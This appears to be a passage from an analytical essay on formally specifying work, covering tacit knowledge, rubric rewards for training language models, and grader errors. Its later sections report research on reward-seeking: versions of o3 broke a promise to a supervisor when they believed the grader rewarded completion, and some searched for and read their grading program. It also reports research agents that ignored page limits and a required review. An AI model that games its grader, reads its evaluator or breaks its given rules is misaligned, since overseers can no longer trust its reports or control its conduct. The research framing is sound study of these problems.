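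In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) uses kindness as an example. A kind person notices other people's feelings, but sometimes the right action upsets somebody because another person's rights matter more. Suppose a tearful customer asks the refund desk where her former partner's parcel went. A kind employee would comfort her without giving her the address. The shop could write a rule for that case, but McDowell thought that however carefully people wrote down their moral outlook, they would meet cases where applying the code mechanically struck them as wrong, even if they had not changed their minds.

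McDowell doesn't prove this, but he says an unprejudiced reader should find it implausible that any adult moral outlook fits into a code. He then attacks one reason for expecting a code, which is that people tend to assume anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the ordinary rule and a strange one, so no finite record of behaviour can show that a particular rule guided it.

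That is a good reason not to assume that a kind person follows a hidden code. But it doesn't show that nobody could write a code that gives the same answers. The same doubt applies to "add 2", which a program can specify perfectly. *Virtues and rules* calls the philosophers' complaint about "mechanical" rules a familiar rhetorical trope. McDowell's observation about exceptions is more persuasive than the argument from Wittgenstein, and it matches what the builders of expert systems experienced.

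McDowell's observation is a more direct threat to formal specification than Dreyfus's view, because it is about which actions count as right, while Dreyfus was mainly concerned with how experts perform.

### The sceptical argument

These ideas suggest an argument against specifying most valuable work:

1. Most valued work depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can state tacit knowledge.
3. What nobody can state, nobody can formally specify.
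4. Therefore, nobody can formally specify most valued work.

The conclusion is about work, but the second and third premises are about knowledge. The conclusion follows only if specifying a piece of work means specifying the knowledge people use to do it.

### How much valued work is tacit?

Whether most valued work is tacit depends heavily on what "valued" means. Autor (2022) explains in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* that workers' pay depends on both what they produce and how scarce their abilities are. Once software can do a calculation, such as payroll, people can earn almost nothing by doing it themselves, even though the result is as useful as before.

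The claim that most valued work is tacit is probably close to true if "valued" means well paid, partly because work stops being well paid once somebody codifies it. The claim is much less certain if "valued" means useful, because a great deal of useful work now follows explicit rules. Nobody in this debate has measured how much of the value of work comes from tacit knowledge.

Most jobs also combine both kinds of knowledge. Autor's 2014 example is a construction worker, whose judgment becomes more valuable when an excavator does the digging. A refund may depend on both an employee's sense of what is fair and a lookup that a program can check completely. Even if nearly every job relies on tacit knowledge, a large part of each could still be specified.

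According to *The AI Expertise Paradox* in Issues in Science and Technology, Autor argued in a recent podcast that high-level judgment remains essential even as AI makes routine knowledge work less valuable. But Autor also noted in 2022 that people are often unreliable at complex, high-stakes decisions. Some of what looks like tacit expertise in those decisions may therefore be inconsistency, which nobody would want in a specification.

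### Can tacit knowledge be stated?

Polanyi and Collins give reasons to reject the second premise as it stands. Polanyi allowed that an observer might discover what the cyclist cannot put into words, and Collins thinks that people could state two of the three kinds of tacit knowledge.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture, which is close to the premise that most valued work is tacit. Cheng reasons that if a set of human-readable rules completely described what a language model does, it would be equivalent to an expert system, and that no such set can exist because expert systems are weaker than language models.

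The expert systems that people built were weaker, but this doesn't show that every readable set of rules would be. Even if no set of rules could describe everything a model does, the part left out might not be the valuable part. For example, a language model that correctly applies a €250 limit to invoices is doing valuable work that can be specified in one line.

Cheng also uses an old Chinese story about a cook who cuts up oxen with perfect skill to explain why rules should fail. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules can capture variables that all depend on one another continuously.

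But a formal language can contain more than if-then rules. Physicists routinely write

dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y)

for two quantities that continuously affect each other, and two short equations can define their behaviour exactly. Finding the right equations for the cook's wrist might be hopelessly difficult, but that would be a practical limit. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any phenomenon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such knowledge is impossible to write down in principle.

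### Extracting steps from experts' behaviour

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to write down some tacit knowledge. The study used an existing collection of conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ends with a child making a mistake in mathematics, such as giving 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2. The collection includes the novice tutor's original reply to each mistake and an expert's account of how they would have replied.

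An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It listed eight steps, one of which was to acknowledge the child's effort first.

The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and assigned them to five groups. Every group saw three worked examples, and four also received guidance. Each participant replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The last column shows how far the novices' average scores fell below the experts', after statistical adjustments.

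| Guidance | Participants | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.463 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.088 |

The gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller with the unrestricted steps than with the experts' own guide. Novices with those steps scored slightly higher than the experts, though the difference may be due to chance.

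So the experts' replies contained useful guidance that they had not conveyed clearly in interviews. That is good evidence against the claim that nobody can state tacit knowledge, but the guidance may not have been very deep. The extracted steps had an advantage over the experts' guide because they led to more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness could have been chance. About 60% of the replies written with the extracted steps began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o wrote the steps without the conversations.

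Tutoring centres already publish advice like this. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored about the same overall with general tips from a college website as with the extracted steps. The tips led to higher scores for caring and lower scores for usefulness. The extracted steps led to higher overall scores than the tips when GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations. The researchers never gave the tips to novices, so some of what the novices gained may have been relational knowledge that got too little emphasis in the interviews.

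The scores have limits too. GPT-4o's overall ranking of replies agreed fairly well with that of eight experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71), but the correlation for usefulness was only 0.54. Nobody tested whether the children would have learned more. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from steps it had extracted itself. GPT-4o is now old too, so current models can probably extract more.

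Cheng could reply that eight steps capture only the surface of good teaching. That may be true, but it is much weaker than the claim that rules capture nothing valuable.

### Stating the result instead of the method

The third premise is weakest when a result is easy to check. In July 2026, as Chuma and colleagues report, somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture concerns maps, built from polynomials, that move each point in space to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one. To refute it, a map F and two points a and b only have to satisfy

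det J(F) = c, where c ≠ 0

F(a) = F(b), where a ≠ b

because no map can send one point back to two different places.

A program can check both lines quickly. Finding the map was far harder, and the mathematician Terence Tao said the construction looked like a "massive miracle". Whatever skill led the model to the map remains in the model's weights, and the specification doesn't need to mention that skill. Herbert Simon argued more generally, in a 1976 reply to Polanyi, that people can pose a problem properly without tacit foreknowledge of the answer, as long as they can test a proposed solution and have some method of producing candidates.

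Chuma and colleagues object that such tests only move the tacit part of the work into the search. They also point out that people may be unable to explain the results they get this way. The two lines above completely specify a counterexample, but they would be an incomplete specification if mathematicians wanted to understand why the conjecture fails.

Bread is a harder case. Collins analysed the work of a master baker and concluded that machines could do much of it, but he thought they could not judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A bakery can catch many bad loaves by setting limits on weight, moisture and crust colour. But whether a dense crumb is a fault or part of a particular bread's character depends on what people in that place expect. To judge this, an inspector needs the same knowledge the baker uses.

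| Task | Can people state the method? | Can people state what counts as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a payroll | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the Jacobian counterexample | Not fully | Yes |
| Baking an acceptable loaf | In part | In part |
| Settling a complaint fairly | In part | In part, and supervisors may disagree |

Polanyi's paradox mostly concerns the middle column, while a specification of results needs only the last one. Nobody can put into words how to ride a bicycle, Polanyi's own example, but the condition for success is simply that the rider travels from one end of the street to the other without falling off.

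Sceptics would therefore do better to argue that people can recognize success in most valued work only by using tacit judgment. This avoids confusing knowledge with work, and McDowell's exceptions support the claim for kindness and fairness. But evidence that experts can't explain their methods doesn't establish the claim for most work. To test it, researchers could ask experienced people in many jobs to write acceptance tests before seeing a set of finished work, then compare the test results with those people's own judgments of the work.

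### The claim that harm cannot be specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to establish a limit by mathematics instead. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about whether a random situation is harmful, and I(O; S) is the amount of that uncertainty which the specification removes. Young's theorem is that, for any standard external to the specification,

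I(O; S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch has two steps. Because the standard is external, it contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would determine the standard completely, which contradicts the first step. By definition, though,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty left after consulting the specification. The theorem therefore says only that H(O | S) is greater than zero, and Young has already assumed this by taking "external" to mean "containing information that the specification lacks".

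If "external" only means that somebody else sets the standard, the theorem is false. Suppose a shop counts a product as harmful exactly when it is on the government's recall list, and the list covers one in ten of the shop's products. H(O) is then about 0.47 bits. A specification that copies the list removes all of this uncertainty, even though the government wrote the list. A gap opens if the list changes and the shop doesn't update its copy, but regular updates can close it.

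Young also proposes estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about what is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system for medical triage must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury. But the theorem assumes every situation has one true label. If informed doctors disagree because they weigh the injuries differently, there may be no single standard for the specification to fail to capture. A hospital could create a standard by adopting a policy on such cases, and it could write that policy down exactly, though some doctors would still think it was wrong.

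Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions about external standards. It is still plausible that people's idea of harm goes beyond anything they have written, but we would have to study cases to find out. We cannot tell from the inequality whether a specification would miss one harmful action in three or one in a million.

### Skills that machines learn from examples

Before machines could learn from examples, engineers could automate only the tasks they could describe in explicit rules. Arguments about whether a task could be automated therefore had much in common with arguments about whether it could be specified.

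Autor's 2022 paper explains how machine learning changed this. If a rule defines chairs by their legs and back, it will exclude some stools, while a looser rule will include tables. But a program trained on labelled photographs can recognize chairs very accurately without anyone writing the rule. The program usually can't explain the rule it learned. Autor calls this "Polanyi's revenge" because, in his view, computers now know more than they can tell us.

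The old argument about automation therefore no longer works. It depended on the assumption that people must state the rules of a task before a machine can do it, but language models now write persuasive paragraphs, one of Autor's examples from 2014, without anyone having stated the rules. The argument about specification doesn't depend on that assumption, because a program that checks whether paragraphs are persuasive still needs a condition to check, and training a model to write them doesn't produce that condition.

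The trained model itself could serve as the condition, since its weights are exact and "the classifier labels this object a chair" is a valid atomic proposition. The specification would then describe what the classifier accepts, which may differ from what people would call a chair. Finding out how often it differs requires comparing the classifier's labels with people's judgments. That works well for chairs, because people mostly agree about them, but not for the late birthday present, because the supervisors disagree about it.

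Researchers could also try to turn what a model has learned back into statements, as Cho and colleagues did with the tutors' replies. But their steps are in ordinary English, and checking them takes judgment too. A program can easily check whether a reply to a child begins with "Good try", but it is much harder to specify when a child who has just made the same mistake for the fourth time would find those words encouraging.

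## Can a task be specified in part, with language and judgment covering the rest?

Many proposals for agents use a formal specification for what must and must not happen, and have a person or a model judge the rest by a standard written in ordinary language or learned from examples. For example, a program can ensure that a tutoring agent never shares a child's address, even if a person has to judge whether its replies are encouraging. Framed agency, from business process management, makes a similar division.

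### Dividing up the refund desk's work

The shop could apply the split to all three of its requirements.

| Requirement | What a program enforces | What needs language or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before a refund | It blocks any refund that comes before a successful lookup | Almost nothing, because the shop has already decided what counts as proof |
| Escalate if the customer is distressed | It keeps the session open until a colleague has been alerted, once a message has the label "distressed" | Labelling the messages |
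| Settle the complaint fairly | It keeps the refund within a permitted range | Choosing an amount within the range and explaining it |

For the birthday present that arrived three weeks late, the policy guarantees a refund of the $6 shipping fee. The manager could also let the agent add up to $20 for goodwill, and have the monitor reject any refund below $6 or above $26. This range limits how much a poor judgment can cost either side, though it doesn't define a fair settlement. The supervisors don't have to agree on the right amount before the agent starts work.

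The distress rule is only as reliable as its labels, so the shop could choose a labeller that raises too many alarms rather than too few, and let the colleague who receives them decide what to do.

A fairness standard can't block a tool call the way the identity rule can, because people may disagree about whether the call violates the standard. Developers more often use such standards during training.

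### Training on a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria written in ordinary language, and a grader scores each one separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and surveys its spread through the evaluation and training of language models. Rubrics suit training because a program can add up the scores even when only a person or a model can assign them.

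Several later methods build on the one that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of about seven or eight criteria. It labels each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall".
2. The model in training answers the question 16 times.
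3. A grading model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program combines these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO, the training method from the AgentLTL experiment, uses these rewards to update the model.

The reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In a variant, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall, although nobody can see how the grader weighs the criteria.

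Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Compared with training on a grader's overall mark without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves more caution because GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so a model that had learned the grader's quirks would do well on both.

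In a further experiment, they varied what the grader saw during training and tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
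| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat grading against a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, so writing criteria need not be expensive. But the best model-written rubrics depended on reference answers, and the shop has no reference answer for the late present because its supervisors disagree. It could still write a rubric that rewards an agent for acknowledging the missed birthday and explaining the amount, but a reply could meet both criteria while offering too little.

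### How extras can outweigh a dangerous mistake

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acid build-up should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, correcting the whole deficit would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the doctor should begin with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on that question's rubric under the training weights. Answer A is thorough but recommends 500 milliequivalents, while Answer B is brief and recommends 150.

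| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
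| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = **0.81** | 3.6 ÷ 5.3 = **0.68** |

Training would favour the answer with more than three times the recommended dose. The label "essential" gives the dose criterion a weight of 1.0, but the three smaller criteria that Answer B misses add up to 1.7.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate. The reward becomes 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum. Answer A would get 0 and Answer B would keep its 0.68. A gate would also fix the problem in AgentLTL's reward, where refunding an unverified stranger scored almost as well as forgetting a confirmation message.

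If every attempt scores 0 at the gate, the reward can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, which is also the weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, preserve some of these differences by using several score levels to train a model to write small web applications. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scores 0, and one that would fail when it runs scores 0.1. An application that passes these checks scores between 0.2 and 1, depending on how well it meets a rubric of user-facing requirements. The trained model passed 41.25% of the tasks on the MiniAppBench benchmark, 14.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. The method also concentrates training on the lines of code that probably caused each fault, which may account for part of the gain.

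It isn't clear how often a weighted sum causes trouble in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. But a few answers with dangerous doses could easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,000 conversations.

### Sending each criterion to a suitable checker

Yu and colleagues also have a program score any criterion it can check. For a question about a clock in a picture, one criterion might be that the answer gives the time as 3:40. A language model extracts the time from the answer without being shown the correct time, so it can't copy the correct time by mistake. A program then compares the two times. A language model scores other criteria, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

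A judgment doesn't become checkable just because a model records it as a value. A program could test whether a model had answered "true" to "the settlement is fair", but the model alone would have judged whether it was fair.

A program could check 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their grader. This figure is weak evidence about office work, because the tasks were questions about images, most with a known answer. Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on three such datasets and compared their method with rewards based only on the final answer. The table gives average scores on 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before this training.

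| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with both kinds of checker |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Checking the final answer produced most of the improvement, and the rubric added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The researchers used the same 15 benchmarks to pick the best saved version from each run and to report its score, so all the trained models' scores are somewhat optimistic.

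The program helped more against bad answers that looked good. Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty responses and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit. On responses designed to fool the grader, it did so for 18.0% of criteria with the program and 21.2% without it. On responses that never stated a final answer, the figures were 11.5% and 15.1%. The program made almost no difference on ordinary responses. The remaining errors on checkable criteria came largely from the model that extracts the values, since comparing two times is trivial.

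A program and a rubric can also judge different parts of the work. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, collected training examples for a software agent by sampling several possible next steps and having a model use a rubric to choose the best one. They kept a finished run only if its code passed every unit test. The tests can't distinguish an agent that works efficiently from one that keeps trying to open files that don't exist, because both may end with correct code. The rubric favours useful habits, such as writing a script that reproduces the bug. Agents trained on these examples fixed more bugs than agents trained on runs selected by tests alone.

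### When the grader makes mistakes

Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm. Suppose an answer truly meets a criterion with probability p, and the grader reverses its verdict at random with probability e. The expected score is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6p. A better answer still scores higher on average, so training moves in the right direction, though more slowly. The result fits an earlier experiment on coding tasks, in which random errors in up to 20% of test results lowered a model's score by only about one point.

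A real grader's mistakes are less random. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using language models of very different prices as graders. The tasks were medical, legal and financial questions with expert rubrics. Three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the results.

Models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as grader scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best grader in each setting, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models. Choosing the cheapest grader that met a minimum standard of accuracy cut costs by 99.7% but lowered scores by 2.7 points on average. On the full medical test, the loss was 6.2 points, more than half of the possible improvement.

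The subtitle, "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards", is too broad. Training with a weak grader, LFM2 24B, made the smallest Qwen model worse. Qwen3 8B also got worse when it graded its own training. On the harder medical questions, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B agreed with the expensive models about equally often (both had an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Gemma was one of the best graders. The number of mistakes therefore matters less than which answers they reward, although Plesner and colleagues didn't establish why those two graders had opposite effects.

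They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results of the training runs, so a team couldn't have used their method to pick it in advance. They didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, train with any of the three expensive models, or specifically test whether the trained models had learned to exploit their graders.

### When the model learns what the grader likes

Training can turn a small bias in the grader into a large change in behaviour. If the shop's grader gives extra credit for long apologies, the agent will produce more of them, whether or not customers want them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw this pattern when they trained a small model to write stories with a fixed rubric. Its training reward kept rising, but a stronger model's comparisons of its stories with the untrained version's showed no consistent improvement.

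The remedy was to add a new criterion every 100 training steps and give it half of the total weight. The grader also compared pairs of stories instead of scoring each one separately. The resulting model won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. Human readers preferred the first model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. Changing the criteria during training makes a grader harder to exploit, but someone still has to write good criteria.

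A model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences.

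Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
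| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was usually honest if it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. It would therefore have looked trustworthy in an ordinary test where the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests similarly raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

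These versions of o3 were never released to the public, and the results apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested. The invented documents may also have made one side's preference more vivid in some way the researchers missed, but the change between the two versions is still too large to dismiss.

For the refund desk, this is a strong reason to enforce the identity rule while the agent works, in addition to rewarding compliance in training. A monitor blocks an unverified refund whether the agent is trying to help the customer or to please a grader. The monitor has to be out of the agent's reach, since some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it. The fairness standard has no similar safeguard, so the shop would have to have samples of real settlements reviewed by people whose preferences the agent had no chance to learn.

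### When words cost more than a formal language

The shop may still have reason to use formal rules, even though ordinary language is flexible. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend argue in *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (ICML 2026) that some things take less effort to describe formally.

Requests differ in how much they leave open. A manager who asks for "any cheerful banner" for the shop's website may not care which one appears, but one who asks for "a professional banner" expects the designer to infer several unstated requirements, and may discover others only after seeing a draft.

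Task specificity, written σ, measures how closely the result has to match the one the user has in mind. Formally, it is the smallest amount of information that the result must share with the imagined one to be acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance for failure. If all possible results are equally likely, and the tolerance is negligible, this becomes

σ = log₂(number of possible results ÷ number of acceptable results)

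If 64 of 1,024 possible banners are acceptable, σ is log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits. If only one is acceptable, σ is 10 bits.

The cost of a description is its length. Wagner and colleagues say that a description in ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ bits. The "translation gap" Δ is the price of using a language made for every subject to describe one particular kind of thing. A full formal description needs H + R bits, where H is the uncertainty about which result the user has in mind and R is the formal language's redundancy. Ordinary language can't be shorter once σ reaches

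σ* = H + R − Δ

Suppose H is 10 bits for the banners, R is 1 and Δ is 4. The crossover then comes at 7 bits.

| Acceptable banners | σ | Ordinary language, at least | Full formal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 bits | 4 bits | 11 bits |
| 64 | 4 bits | 8 bits | 11 bits |
| 8 | 7 bits | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| 1 | 10 bits | 14 bits | 11 bits |

The theorem assumes that the formal language is efficient enough for R to be smaller than Δ. Otherwise the crossover falls outside the possible range. It also assumes that ordinary language has no redundancy and that one description produces an acceptable result without back-and-forth. Relaxing these two assumptions would favour formal languages. The theorem also ignores the effort of learning a formal language, and counting that effort would favour ordinary language.

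The first row of the table shows a flaw in the proof. If every banner is acceptable, the user doesn't need to describe anything, but the formula still gives 4 bits because the proof adds the whole translation gap to every description, however vague. A crossover still exists, because the number of bits needed in ordinary language starts at zero, can only rise with σ, and exceeds the number needed in the formal language when only one banner is acceptable. But the formula doesn't give the value of σ at which the crossover occurs.

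A larger limitation is that the theorem treats formal specification as writing out the complete result, such as the program or the image itself. The refund desk's identity rule is also formal, but it fits on one line and leaves nearly everything about the conversation open. The theorem is therefore relevant to choosing between writing a program and describing it to a model, but hardly relevant to deciding whether to write a short rule in temporal logic. Wagner and colleagues' advice to choose a language separately for each part of a task applies more widely, and the shop divided its three requirements this way.

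### The case for ordinary language alone

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in London in June 2025 that the new programming language is called "human". On this view, people will tell a model what they want, and the remaining difficulties are engineering problems that better models will solve.

Several points favor specifying a task only in part. Companies have always given staff most of their instructions in ordinary language. A capable agent can ask about ambiguities, notice outdated rules and handle cases nobody foresaw. Strict procedures, by contrast, made several strong models less accurate. Models can also write the formal parts themselves, as they now do for many planning problems, so the user may never see a formula.

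Wagner and colleagues reply that even a perfect model can't remove the translation gap, but the gap can shrink. A manager who writes "like the last banner, but blue" specifies hundreds of details in six words, because the model can open the last banner. As models get access to more of a company's files, people will be able to specify more in short requests. Wagner and colleagues would probably call this a mixture of formal and ordinary language, since the old banner is an exact object. Their evidence of trouble with coding assistants dates from 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

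I think the case for ordinary language is strong for most of what the refund agent does, including how it explains a settlement, but much weaker for the identity rule. Even if a future agent followed the written rule in 99.99% of sessions, a company that makes a million refunds a year would still pay about 100 unverified people, and fraudsters would look for wording that causes the failures. A monitor costs little to run and stops those refunds. Better models don't remove that advantage, and they make the monitor easier to write.

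### Research that experts rejected

People, rather than a rubric or program, make the final judgment on some work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

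The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers found no sign of faked results. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to poorly chosen data, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. For example, one agent tried a few detection methods and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work.

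The agents knew the conference's review criteria, and an AI reviewer used them as a rubric for each draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

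They also broke rules that a program could have enforced. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. The researchers had required 48 hours of exploration before writing, but let a second model waive this if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent settled on its method after about five hours. A stricter program could have enforced the page limit and the 48 hours, but it couldn't have made the agents choose better data.

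The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already sceptical about AI rapidly improving itself. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. Still, two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

The study can't show whether an AI reviewer could replace the experts, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could test this by mixing the original papers with the agents' and having AI reviewers rank them all. If the rankings matched the experts' views across many papers, an AI reviewer might be good enough to guide an agent's work. Developers would then have to check whether the reviewer still agreed with the experts after agents had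 trained against it.
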